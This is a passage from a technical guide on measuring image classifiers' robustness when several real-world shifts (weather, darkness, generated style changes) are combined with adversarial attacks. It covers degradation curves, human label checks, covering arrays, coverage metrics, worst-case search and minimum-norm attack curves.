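3. Apply each factor alone to the same few thousand pictures at closely spaced severities, and interpolate to the severity that gives the target loss.
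4. Check the chosen severities on fresh pictures. With 5,000 pictures and an accuracy near 68%, the standard error is about 0.7 points.
5. Fix the severities and the order of the changes, then make the combinations. The order should follow what happens when someone takes a photograph: light and weather come before lens blur, and blur comes before sensor noise and compression.

As an invented example, suppose the target is 68% and fog lowers the average reference accuracy from 76% to 73% at severity 1 and 66% at severity 2. Interpolating linearly between those two severities gives a fog severity of about 1.7. Motion blur might reach the target at severity 1.2, and darkness at severity 3.

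Steps that are equal for one network can be very unequal for another. On the hardest setting of Continuously Changing Corruptions, the ResNet-50 used for calibration scores 1.5%, while ViT-B/16, which has a different design, scores 22%. The procedure therefore uses several reference networks, and it helps to print each defence's loss for each factor alone beside its curve. Some factors, such as the change from a city street to a country lane, have no severity to adjust, so the tester can only measure the step and report it.

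A perceptual scale is an alternative to reference networks. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, point out that the same brightness setting makes a bright picture harder to read and a dark one easier. They therefore measure severity picture by picture as

Δv = max(0, 1 − VIF),

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's information a person can still extract. A Δv of 0 means no visible degradation and 1 means that nothing of the original remains. On this scale, ImageNet-C's five settings leave large gaps, and its motion-blurred pictures cover only a third of the range.

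Those gaps affect comparisons between networks. Two networks performed almost equally on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, which contains hardly any mild noise, but one was better over the full range of noise levels. The scale works for changes to pixels, such as blur and noise, but not for changes of viewpoint, so anyone who tests viewpoint will still need reference networks.

### Generated images with adjustable shifts

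Image generators can put a bicycle on a country lane, which corruptions cannot do, and Dünkel and colleagues show how to adjust the strength of such a change. They began with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which turns a text prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps.

A text-to-image model's pictures of a class can differ from ImageNet's. The researchers therefore used textual inversion to learn a new "word" for each class from ImageNet's own pictures, and put that word in the prompt. In a trial on 100 classes, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 74% of the resulting pictures, compared with 68% when the prompt used the ordinary class name.

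Next they trained a LoRA adapter, a compact set of changes to the generator's weights, for every pair of class and shift. If θ stands for the original weights and θ_LoRA for the adapter, the generator runs with

θ* = θ + s·θ_LoRA,

and the scale s works as a slider. At s = 0 there is no shift, and larger values bring, say, heavier snow. They left the adapter off for the first quarter of the noise-removal steps, when the layout of the picture takes shape, so that the fox under heavy snow stands roughly where it stood in the clear. There were 14 shifts, eight of style and six of weather, and 100 classes. The 1,400 adapters took about 2,000 hours of GPU time to train.

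Strong shifts sometimes turned the object into something else, so a filter ran four checks on each picture. Two used CLIP to compare the picture with captions, one naming the class and the other naming both class and shift. The other two compared the picture with its unshifted version, using features from CLIP and from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. The filter discarded any picture that failed two of the four checks.

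To test the filter, Dünkel and colleagues had people label the doubtful cases in a set of about 18,000 pictures. The filter caught 88% of the pictures that no longer showed their intended class and wrongly rejected 12% of the good ones. A filter based only on CLIP captions caught 90% but wrongly rejected 36%. The wrongly rejected pictures tend to be hard to classify, so the caption-only filter made a ResNet-50 look more robust than it was. Of 420,000 generated pictures, 192,168 were included in the benchmark. People checked a random sample of 300 of these and found three that did not show the right object.

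They ran more than 40 classifiers on the benchmark without attacking any of them. The table shows the accuracy of four, averaged over all 14 shifts.

| Classifier | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| DeiT3-H | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 87% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 81% |

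ConvNeXt-B started one point ahead of DeiT3-H and finished two behind. CLIP started four points behind ResNet-50 and finished nine ahead, although part of that may be an artefact, because the filter used CLIP to choose which pictures to keep. Whether the ranking changed also depended on the type of shift. Under a painting-style shift, a plain vision transformer (ViT) was ahead of the other designs at low strength and behind them at high strength. Under a cartoon-style shift, the order stayed the same at every strength.

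All of this concerns severity. For more than one factor, Dünkel and colleagues offer only a demonstration in which they add a snow adapter and a cartoon adapter together:

θ* = θ + s₁·θ_snow + s₂·θ_cartoon.

The example pictures show both changes, but there are no accuracy figures for them. The filter was tuned on snow and cartoon style separately, so anyone who stacks adapters this way has to check it again on the combinations.

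*Dataset Interfaces* uses the same learned words but switches each shift on or off through the prompt, as in "a photo of a dog on the beach". This takes less compute because new shifts need no training, and a tester can write two or three changes into one prompt. However, there is no slider to adjust a shift's strength, and the layout may change along with the shift. The share of images that passed its filter fell from 93% without a shift to 80% "in the grass" and 60% "in the water", so the filter may well reject even more images when shifts are combined.

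Its best-known example shows why the learned words matter. An ImageNet classifier scored 2% on images generated from the ordinary prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass", but its accuracy fell only from 90% to 75% when the prompt used the learned word for "plate". ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, while the ordinary prompt produced empty ones, and empty plates alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to 6%. A tester using the ordinary prompt would have recorded k = 1 when two factors had changed, and attributed the drop to the grass.

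### Checking that the label survives

The most serious threat to a degradation curve is that the images become unrecognisable as more factors shift. Darkness can hide a bicycle's outline and rain can blur what is still visible, until nobody could tell that the image shows a bicycle. Accuracy then falls as the number of shifted factors, k, increases, even for a perfect classifier.

This can happen with a single factor. Of the pictures that Dünkel and colleagues used to test their filter, 2,966 showed the right object at s = 0, but only 2,110 of these still clearly did at s = 2.5. Without a filter, a classifier that recognised all 2,110 and failed on the rest would have scored 71%.

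The most direct control is to measure human accuracy at each k by showing people a sample from each shell and asking what the object is. Shen and colleagues did this for corruptions of increasing severity, with 7,718 participants and 14 types of corruption. Accuracy fell slowly at first, then much faster beyond a turning point that varied with the type of corruption. Two changes that are each harmless alone could therefore push an image past the turning point when combined. Their data can't be used to test this, because they applied the corruptions one at a time.

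Their participants saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, to make the comparison with networks fair. A label check has a different purpose, so people should have as long as they like and be able to answer "can't tell". They should also say which shifts they can see. In the generated pictures of Dünkel and colleagues, the shift was clearly identifiable in 24% of cases at s = 1 and 84% at s = 2.5. If a picture labelled "snowy" has no visible snow, its k is too high, which makes the classifier look better than it is.

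In an invented example, people can read 90% of the pictures at k = 2 and 60% at k = 3, while a classifier's accuracy falls from 72% to 42%. If the classifier gets every unreadable picture wrong, its accuracy on the readable ones falls from 80% to 70%. The increase in unreadable pictures then accounts for two thirds of the 30-point drop. It is better to measure accuracy on the readable pictures directly, and to decide before the attack which pictures are readable.

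An image that people fail to recognise may still contain the information needed to classify it. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the three best networks were more accurate than people under very heavy Gaussian noise (Δv above 0.85). People can also have a good reason to disagree with the label. ImageNet has a "comic book" class, and Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may choose it when a picture takes on a cartoon style. Whether that is a mistake is debatable, but testers can avoid the problem by dropping any factor whose levels resemble one of the labels.

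If a reference model trained on the shifted conditions can classify new images from those conditions, the images still contain usable information. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on about 12,000 corrupted images. Its average accuracy over the full range of glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, rose from 47% to 65%, so much of the original loss came from unfamiliarity with the blur. For a degradation curve, the tester would train one such model on all the test conditions, using source photographs that are not in the test set, and plot its accuracy beside the defences'. The model is not competing with the defences, because no test condition is shifted relative to its training data (k = 0).

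The reference model's accuracy is only a rough lower bound on the share of images that can be classified correctly, since a better network might classify more. With generated images, the accuracy can also be too high. When each class has its own adapter, each adapter may leave a faint trace in its images, and a network trained on them could learn the trace instead of the object. A high score is more convincing if people can also recognise the objects.

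The curve has to start from unaltered images generated by the same process as the shifted ones, because generated pictures differ from photographs even at s = 0. The ResNet-50 in the table scores 80% on ImageNet's real validation photographs but 91% on the unshifted generated images, partly because the benchmark covers only 100 classes. At s = 2.5 it scores 72%, which is 19 points below the generated baseline. The drop would seem to be only 8 points if measured from the photographs.

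The same rule applies to the other sources. A renderer should also produce the training condition, and the baseline for programmed corruptions should go through the same resizing and compression as the corrupted images. ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even its noise images contain a second, weak corruption. For a defended classifier, the tester should also attack the baseline images, using the same attack and ε, because the generator may change robust accuracy and clean accuracy by different amounts.

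## Deciding which combinations to test

Mallak and Maalouf's five-factor grid has 96 conditions. At 1,000 pictures per condition, a tester needs 96,000 labelled pictures, and a 100-step attack on them requires 9.6 million forward and backward passes through each defended network. This takes a lot of data and computation but is possible. Ten factors with three levels each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conditions, and each additional three-level factor triples that number.

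When testing the whole grid is impractical, the choice of combinations depends on what the tester wants to learn. Randomly sampling conditions with k shifted factors gives an estimate of average accuracy at that k. A covering array includes every combination of levels within any small set of factors at least once. A search looks for the worst condition but doesn't estimate typical accuracy.

### Sampling evenly within each shell

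Suppose a shell has N conditions and the tester draws m of them, each with the same chance, then attacks n different pictures in each. If robust accuracy averages p and varies between conditions with standard deviation S, the standard error of the estimated R(k) is roughly

√[ (S²/m)·(1 − m/N) + p(1 − p)/(m·n) ].

The first term comes from leaving conditions out and vanishes when m = N. The second comes from the limited number of pictures.

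With 24 conditions at k = 2, p = 50%, S = 10 points and a budget of 1,200 attacked pictures, testing six conditions with 200 pictures each gives a standard error of 3.8 points for the average. Testing all 24 with 50 pictures each reduces it to 1.4 points. Spreading the pictures thinly is therefore much better for estimating the average, unless each new condition takes a lot of work to set up. It is bad for any other purpose, because the standard error for a single condition with 50 pictures is about 7 points.

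Estimating R(k) requires every condition to have the same chance of being drawn. Picking a factor at random and then one of its levels gives the factors equal weight. The tester may want this, but it produces a different average from R(k).

### Covering arrays

Software testers have long had the same problem with programs that have many settings. Their solution relies on an observation that NIST, the US standards agency, calls the interaction rule: each software failure involves only a few factors. If every failure involves at most t factors, testing every combination of levels for every set of t factors is in some sense as good as testing everything.

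A t-way combination is a choice of one level for each of t factors, such as "night, rain" for t = 2. The t-way coverage of a test set is the share of all t-way combinations that appear in it. A covering array is a list of tests with 100% t-way coverage. Finding the shortest one is computationally hard, according to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, so practical tools generate arrays that are nearly the shortest. NIST's free tool, ACTS, generates covering arrays and lets the tester rule out impossible combinations.

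The 96-condition grid has 66 pairs of levels, and each test covers ten of them. Season and weather alone form 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, and a test can include only one of these, so covering every pair takes at least 12 tests. Covering every triple takes at least 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The array below covers every pair in 12 tests. Its last column gives k for a classifier trained only on dry, rural summer days with cars.

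| Season | Weather | Scene | Time | Road users | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Dry | Rural | Night | Animals | 2 |
| Summer | Rain | Urban | Day | Cars | 2 |
| Summer | Snow | Urban | Night | Cars | 3 |
| Autumn | Dry | Urban | Day | Animals | 3 |
| Autumn | Rain | Rural | Night | Cars | 3 |
| Autumn | Snow | Rural | Day | Animals | 3 |
| Winter | Dry | Urban | Night | Cars | 3 |
| Winter | Rain | Rural | Day | Animals | 3 |
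| Winter | Snow | Urban | Day | Cars | 3 |
| Spring | Dry | Rural | Day | Cars | 1 |
| Spring | Rain | Urban | Night | Animals | 5 |
| Spring | Snow | Rural | Night | Animals | 4 |

If summer snow is impossible, the tester can delete the third row, and the other 11 still cover every remaining pair.

The last column shows why this array can't produce a degradation curve. Seven of the 12 tests have k = 3 and only one has k = 1. That one is a dry spring day, so the curve's first step would measure only the move from summer to spring, and night, rain and snow would never appear alone. This skew is expected, because an array that uses the levels of each factor equally often has the same mean k as the whole grid, 2.92. Adding the eight single-factor conditions by hand covers k = 1, but only 2 of the 24 possible conditions at k = 2 would be tested.

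A program usually gets the same result every time it runs a test, so one run is enough. But a classifier gets some share of the night pictures right, and one picture per row gives little information about that share.

Covering arrays are better for finding conditions to investigate. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, used one to test a simulated car that relied on a camera and an object-detection network. A pedestrian stepped out from beside a parked car while the tests varied speeds, positions, the model of the parked car, and the colours of the car and the pedestrian's clothes. The array's 195 tests covered all triples of the four factors the researchers considered most critical and all pairs of the rest. The car hit something in 67 tests. An optimiser then started from the near misses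 among the other tests and found five more collisions.

Some of the detector's errors depended on combinations. When the car and the pedestrian's trousers were both white, the detector missed one model of car, but with another model it found the car and missed the pedestrian. Tuncali and colleagues chose the scenario to be difficult, so the 67 collisions don't show how often the car would crash in general. They warn that a fault may depend on a combination of more than t factors, and recommend adding other kinds of test, such as random sampling.

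### Counting the combinations missing from training

Ordinary coverage compares a test set with everything possible. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing two datasets with each other instead. If T is the set of t-way combinations in the test data and S the set in the training data, set-difference combinatorial coverage is

|T \ S| / |T|,

the share of the test data's combinations that are absent from training. It is 0 if training contains them all and 1 if it contains none.

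With one training condition and five factors, a test picture has ten pairs of levels. The pairwise score, which counts the pairs absent from training, rises from 4 at k = 1 to 7 at k = 2, 9 at k = 3 and 10 at k = 4, then stays at 10 at k = 5. With more training conditions, the pairwise score can be low even when k is not zero. Suppose the training photographs show dry city days, rainy country days, dry country nights and rainy city nights. A rainy country night has k = 1, but its pairwise score is 0 because each of its three pairs appears in the training data.

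In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) examined whether the score predicts errors. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it uses, and which of 25 regions it falls into when another network compresses it. An image is uncovered if at least one pair of its factor values is absent from the training data.

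| Rotation | Uncovered images | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, uncovered | Test pairs absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1.6% | 96% | 81% | 7% |
| 30° | 3.8% | 76% | 51% | 5% |
| 45° | 16.8% | 49% | 18% | 10% |
| 60° | 21.3% | 31% | 10% | 7% |
| 90° | 31.5% | 21% | 9% | 9% |

Accuracy is lower on uncovered images than on covered ones at every angle. The coverage score in the last column hardly changes while accuracy falls sharply, partly because the score counts a new pair once, whether one image contains it or a thousand do. The share of uncovered images tracks accuracy much more closely. Neither measure explains most of the loss, because accuracy on covered images also falls from 96% to 21%. Rotation is not on the list of factors and enters only indirectly, through the compressed regions, so this example shows what happens when a tester leaves out the factor that matters.

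Cody and colleagues got a closer match by reversing the subtraction, to measure the share of training pairs absent from the test data. That share rose steadily from 4% at 15° to 28% at 90°. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) applied the reversed score to six small tabular datasets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer. The score usually differed between correctly and incorrectly classified examples, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the dataset. Transforming the data first, to move the classes further apart, widened the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons.

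Part of that difference may come from the size of the groups. A small group contains fewer of the training pairs simply because it is small, and a good classifier makes few errors, so its group of errors is small. This would also explain why the difference grew with accuracy. Set-difference coverage is useful for flagging individual pictures as unlike the training data, but the evidence does not support using it in place of measured accuracy. Neither study tested the classifiers under adversarial attack.

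### What a passing test suite misses

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, tested every pairing of their picture and text changes, then checked what smaller test suites would have missed. They used four models that answer questions about pictures. For each of 1,500 questions, they altered the picture in five ways, including blur and noise, and the wording in five ways, including typing errors and odd spacing, each at four strengths. This gave 40 single changes and 20 × 20 = 400 picture-text combinations per question. The models produced 2.6 million answers in total, none of them under adversarial attack.

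For each model, Wan and Wang kept the questions that it answered correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes. This left 540 questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 658 for Qwen3-VL. On these questions, the models failed only about 0.5% and 0.4% of the tests that combined changes, respectively, but they failed 29% and 26% of the questions under at least one combination.

Qwen2.5-VL failed 1,111 combined tests on these questions, but all the failures came from 155 questions, about seven each. If the failures had been scattered at random, around 87% of the questions would have had at least one.

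| Suite passed, after all single changes | Extra tests per question | Qwen2.5-VL: still fails elsewhere | Qwen3-VL: still fails elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| Both changes at full strength | 25 | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| Both changes at equal strength | 100 | 8.1% | 7.0% |

Testing only the extremes therefore misses many failures, partly because Wan and Wang generated each strength in their grid separately. A stronger typing error may hit a different word from a weaker one, so a failure at strength 3 can disappear at strength 4.

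They also compared ways to choose 25 combined tests per question. Random choice found about 43% of the vulnerable questions for both Qwen models. Pairwise covering arrays found 53% and 57%, and taking the strongest combinations first found 65% and 68%. Ranking combinations by how often models had failed on other pictures worked best, finding 81% with the tested model's own failure record and 80% with the records of the other three models. Collecting the tested model's record takes more than 130,000 queries, and collecting the other three models' records takes more than 300,000, so the method makes sense only if the records already exist.

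Repeating the failed tests reproduced about 90% of the failures, so chance variation between runs cannot account for most of them. The percentages depend on the size of the grid. With three picture changes and three text changes instead of five of each, the affected share for Qwen2.5-VL averaged 16%. A figure for "fails somewhere" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of combinations tested.

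### Searching for the worst condition

A search uses the results so far to choose the next combination to test. A search that only minimises accuracy tends to end up at pictures too damaged for anyone to read. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) therefore search for both a large drop in accuracy and a small change to the input. They look for the Pareto front, the set of combinations for which no other combination is at least as good on both counts and better on one.

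Arif and colleagues' image test applies speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation to 10,000 small photographs. Each corruption has six levels, including "off", which makes 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. TESTNAV starts with 110 random combinations, mixes and alters the better ones, and keeps a varied selection for the next round. Arif and colleagues also tested all 1,296, so they knew the true front. They did the same for one task on pairs of questions and two on writing code.

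TESTNAV had to test between 36% and 89% of the combinations to find the whole front. At best, it was 2.15 times as fast as the other searches that found the whole front. It was clearly ahead on images, scoring 0.70 for how early it found the front, against 0.51 for random order. Across the four tasks, each with two measures of similarity, it was best in only three of eight cases, and simpler searches were best in the other five. Arif and colleagues also tuned its settings on these same tasks, so the results may overstate how well it performs.

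Which combinations fall on the front depends on how one measures similarity to the original. Each of the two measures used for images put 27 combinations on the front. The first compares each altered picture with its own original, and 21 of its combinations had one or two active changes. The second compares the whole altered collection with the originals, and 16 of its combinations had three or four. The choice of measure can therefore change a tester's conclusion about how many factors a damaging shift needs. Checking with people that the object is still recognisable, as in the previous section, is slower, but the result is easier to interpret.

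A small grid doesn't need such methods. A tester can try all 96 conditions on a few images, then retest those where the defence does badly.

### Searching over how common each level is

Customers do not send pictures from one condition at a time. They send a mixture, and the mixture can change. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, search for the worst change of this kind. For a yes-or-no factor that occurs with probability q, they move the log-odds by an adjustable amount δ:

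log(q/(1 − q)) → log(q/(1 − q)) + δ.

The probability can have a separate δ for each combination of the other factors that influence it. The robustness set contains every mixture whose δ values satisfy ‖δ‖₂ ≤ λ, and the tester sets λ to keep the changes plausible.

Trying every mixture is hopeless, so Thams and colleagues approximate the expected loss near the original mixture by

L(δ) ≈ L(0) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

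where g holds the slopes of the loss and H its curvature at δ = 0. Both come from the way errors vary with the factors in data the tester already has. Standard algorithms then find the maximum within the limit quickly.

They tried this on generated faces, with a classifier that labels each face male or female and 31 adjustable values. With λ = 2, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In one typical case, the worst mixture raised the share of bald people among older women from 4.7% to 10.9%, among many other small changes. It lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random mixtures at the same distance. With λ = 8, the average drop was 23%, though the approximation gets less reliable as the changes get larger.

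The method only reweights conditions already in the data. It can't put weight on night if there are no night pictures, so a search over the training data stays at k = 0. Once the tester has results from every condition in a shell, the method can find the worst plausible mixture of those conditions, which makes it useful for a degradation curve. It works with any loss, so the tester can count a picture as an error if the attack on it succeeded, though Thams and colleagues did not attack their classifier.

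### A plan for 10,000 attacked pictures

Suppose the street-photograph company can attack at most 10,000 pictures per defence on the 96-condition grid, and has a renderer or generator that can put any source picture into any condition. The budget below allocates 7,200 pictures to the average and 2,800 to the worst case.

1. Choose 1,200 source pictures, balanced across the labels. Use each picture once in every shell, in a condition assigned at random, with nearly equal numbers per condition. This gives R(k) with a standard error of about 1.4 points. Because every shell uses the same pictures, easy and hard ones largely cancel when the tester compares shells.
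2. In each of the five shifted shells, take the three conditions with the lowest robust accuracy and attack 100 new pictures in each. If another defence has already been through the grid, its worst condition can replace one of the three.
3. Pick the lowest condition in each shell from both rounds together, and attack 260 further pictures in it. Report only this last result as the worst case found, with a standard error of about 3 points.

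| k | Conditions | Pictures per condition in step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 8 | 150 |
| 2 | 24 | 50 |
| 3 | 34 | about 35 |
| 4 | 23 | about 52 |
| 5 | 6 | 200 |

Step 3 needs new pictures because the lowest of many noisy results is usually below the true accuracy for that condition. If all 34 conditions at k = 3 had a true robust accuracy of exactly 50%, the lowest score in step 1 would still average about 32%.

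With ten factors, we have too many conditions to test them all, so each picture in step 1 gets its own randomly drawn condition. We can no longer identify the bad conditions from the results. A covering array is a sensible way to choose the candidate conditions for step 2.

The average and the worst case need separate curves. Pooling the pictures would pull the average down, since steps 2 and 3 deliberately revisit bad conditions. The estimated average may also be too high or too low, whereas the true worst condition is, apart from sampling error, at least as bad as the worst one found.

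The worst case also depends on how many conditions a shell contains. If robust accuracy averaged 50% in every shell and varied between conditions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the worst of the 8 conditions at k = 1 would be around 36%, and the worst of the 34 at k = 3 around 29%. The worst-case curve would fall by seven points even though the average stayed the same, so the tester should print the number of conditions searched beside each point on the curve.

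## Attacking the classifier under each shifted condition

Many studies test shifts and attacks separately. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), for example, reports accuracy on corrupted medical images in one experiment and accuracy under AutoAttack in another. Those two figures don't determine how often a classifier fails on images that are both corrupted and attacked. Measuring that requires attacking the shifted images.

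1. Make the shifted picture x_c, at the size and in the format that the classifier will receive.
2. Confirm that people can still read the label, and drop the picture if they can't.
3. Run the classifier on x_c without an attack. If the label is wrong, count the picture as a failure at every ε, because the attacker can simply leave it alone.
4. If the label is right, search for a change δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε that makes the classifier mislabel x_c + δ.
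5. Record the condition, its k, the limit ε and the result.

Averaging the results over a shell gives its robust accuracy, R(k, ε).

### Why the attack starts from the shifted picture

It would be cheaper to compute one perturbation δ₀ on the daylight photograph and add it to the night, rain and fog versions. But δ₀ is only one of the changes that the limit allows, so

max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of loss(f(x_c + δ), y) ≥ loss(f(x_c + δ₀), y).

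The carried-over perturbation can therefore miss failures that a good attack on x_c would find.

A rough calculation shows how much strength δ₀ can lose. Suppose every colour value in the picture affects the loss equally, and the attack moves each value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. If the shift reverses that direction for a quarter of the values, the changes to those values cancel the effect of another quarter, and δ₀ keeps only half its strength. If the shift reverses the direction for half of the values, δ₀ has no net effect.

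Adding δ₀ before shifting the picture usually weakens δ₀ further, because blur and compression remove fine patterns and darkening makes them fainter. This order represents a different attacker, who alters the picture before the shift occurs. Testers should specify in the threat model whether the attacker acts before or after the shift.

### Keeping ε the same in every condition

The limit should apply to the shifted picture, with the same colour scale and resolution throughout. Resolution matters most when p = 2. A perturbation of size ε = 0.5, spread evenly over a 32 × 32 colour picture, changes each value by about 2.3 steps out of 255, but by only 0.3 steps when spread over a 224 × 224 picture.

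Even with these settings fixed, the same ε can be a harder test in one condition than in another. If darkness halves a picture's contrast, a change of 8/255 is as large relative to the remaining contrast as 16/255 was to the original. A real attacker who can edit the file would also have this advantage, so the tester should keep ε the same and mention the loss of contrast when explaining the result.

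A shift can also raise robust accuracy. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* tested adversarially trained networks at ε = 8/255 on versions of CIFAR-10 with different levels of saturation, which pushes colour values towards their extremes. Robust accuracy was 43.2% on the original pictures and 79.7% on strongly saturated ones, although unattacked accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. At least for these retrained networks, attacks at the same ε were much easier to withstand after a change that gives people little trouble in recognising the pictures.

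### The survival rate

Robust accuracy combines pictures lost to the shift with pictures lost to the attack. The survival rate separates them:

survival rate = robust accuracy / unattacked accuracy in the same condition.

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 night pictures correctly, and still labels 480 of those correctly under attack. Its robust accuracy is 48% (480 of 1,000) and its survival rate is 60% (480 of 800). The shift accounts for 200 failures and the attack for another 320.

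The invented classifiers A and B from the first section have these survival rates:

| Invented figures | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 60% | 56% | 53% |
| B | 70% | 57% | 38% | 19% |

B's robust accuracy falls by 50 points between k = 0 and k = 3. If its survival rate had stayed at 70%, the fall would have been only 13 points. The other 37 points are lost because the attack succeeds more often on shifted pictures. For A, the corresponding figures are about 12 and 9 points.

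The survival rate needs to be reported with unattacked accuracy, because a classifier that labels every picture "car" has a survival rate of 100% but is useless. The rate also gets noisier as the number of correctly labelled pictures falls. When the rate is near 50%, its standard error is about 1.8 points with 800 such pictures and 3.5 points with 200. For a whole shell, it is safer to divide average robust accuracy by average unattacked accuracy than to average the separate rates, because averaging the rates gives a condition with ten correct pictures as much weight as one with 900.

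A selection effect can also keep the survival rate level even though the shift has made each picture more vulnerable. The pictures that a classifier still gets right at k = 3 are probably the easy ones, and they may be harder to attack than the ones it now gets wrong. To check for this, the tester can recompute the rate at every k using only the pictures that the classifier labels correctly in all their versions.

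### From one limit to a curve

A single value of ε can hide differences between defences, just as a single value of k can. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, therefore measure the robustness–perturbation curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε. They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel a picture. If d(x) is the size of the smallest change found for picture x, then

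ρ(ε) = the share of pictures with d(x) > ε.

A picture that the classifier gets wrong without an attack has d(x) = 0. One set of distances gives the whole curve of accuracy under attack against ε. For example, if three pictures have distances of 3/255, 6/255 and 10/255, the classifier still gets two right under attack at ε = 4/255 and one right at ε = 8/255.

This curve, like any measured robust accuracy, is an upper bound. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance for each picture lowers it. Scionis and colleagues call the lowest curve obtainable from their whole pool of attacks the attack frontier. Running the whole pool takes many queries (forward or backward passes through the network), so they build smaller ensembles. They start with no attacks and repeatedly give more queries to the attack that moves the ensemble's curve furthest toward the frontier per added query.

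The ensembles were chosen using 17 defended networks and tested on 13 others, with 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet for each network. The table shows how often an ensemble with 12,000 queries per image matched or beat AutoAttack on those 13 networks. With p = 1, the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to individual colour values.

| Measure of size | Over the whole curve | At the standard ε |
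|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| p = 2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| p = ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

At the standard ε for p = ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average, so it remains a good choice for testing a single ε. The comparison over the whole curve is approximate, because AutoAttack tests one ε at a time and Scionis and colleagues had to interpolate between ten values.

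The curves also showed that a defence's rank depends on ε. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences, 17 moved by at least five places over the tested range with p = 2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two with p = ∞. One ImageNet defence led another by 54% to 45% at the standard ε of 4/255 but fell behind at larger values. This was the only such reversal observed above the standard ε for p = ∞, so most of the reordering for p = ∞ presumably happens at smaller values.

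A tester can rank defences without choosing an ε by comparing the area under each defence's curve with the area under a best-case curve, which uses the largest distance that any defence achieves on each picture. The CIFAR-10 defence that ranked first for p = ∞ was in the bottom half for the other measures of size, so the tester still has to choose p to suit the attacker.

All of these pictures were unshifted. An ensemble of attacks that works well on clear photographs may allocate its queries poorly on foggy ones, so a tester should run the whole pool of attacks on a small sample from each shell and check how much the distances shrink.

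### A surface over k and ε

Repeating the robustness–perturbation curve at each k gives a surface. Here is one for the invented classifier A.

| Invented figures | ε = 0 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 92% | 77% | 60% | 28% | 0% |
| k = 1 | 87% | 70% | 52% | 22% | 0% |
| k = 2 | 81% | 63% | 45% | 17% | 0% |
| k = 3 | 74% | 56% | 39% | 14% | 0% |

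Each row gives a robustness–perturbation curve, and each column gives a degradation curve. The first column is unattacked accuracy, and dividing any other entry in a row by the first gives the survival rate. Between k = 0 and k = 3, A loses about a third of its robust accuracy at 8/255 and half of it at 16/255. A claim that a defence "loses a third of its robustness under shift" is therefore incomplete without the value of ε.

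With minimum-norm attacks, testing more values of ε takes no extra queries, so the running time depends on the number of images and the number of queries per image. The times below assume a round figure of 2,000 queries a second, but the actual rate varies with the network and the hardware.

| Plan for one defence | Pictures | Queries per picture | Total queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled grid, quick attack | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40 million | 6 hours |
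| Sampled grid, full attack | 10,000 | 12,000 | 120 million | 17 hours |
| All 96 conditions, full attack | 96,000 | 12,000 | 1.15 billion | 7 days |

Repeating a fixed-limit attack at several values of ε can take more queries. AutoAttack used about 5,100 queries per picture on a defence with 51% robust accuracy, so running it at ten values of ε would take about 50,000 queries per picture if robust accuracy stayed near that level.

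Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save queries when comparing defences. More queries can only lower a measured curve, so if a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the tester can stop attacking the new one. The same reasoning works at each k, provided that both defences face the same pictures. A defence that is behind at k = 0 may still be ahead at k = 3, so the tester shouldn't reject it on the k = 0 result alone.

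### Signs of a weak attack

A weak attack flatters any defence, and if it misses more failures as k grows, it also makes the degradation curve look flatter.

Suppose unattacked accuracy falls from 92% to 74% between k = 0 and k = 3, while true robust accuracy falls from 50% to 30%. If the attack finds 95% of the vulnerable pictures at k = 0 but only 80% at k = 3, measured robust accuracy falls from 52% to 39%, which is 13 points instead of the true 20. The attack could miss more pictures at k = 3 if fog or darkness made the gradients less useful to it.

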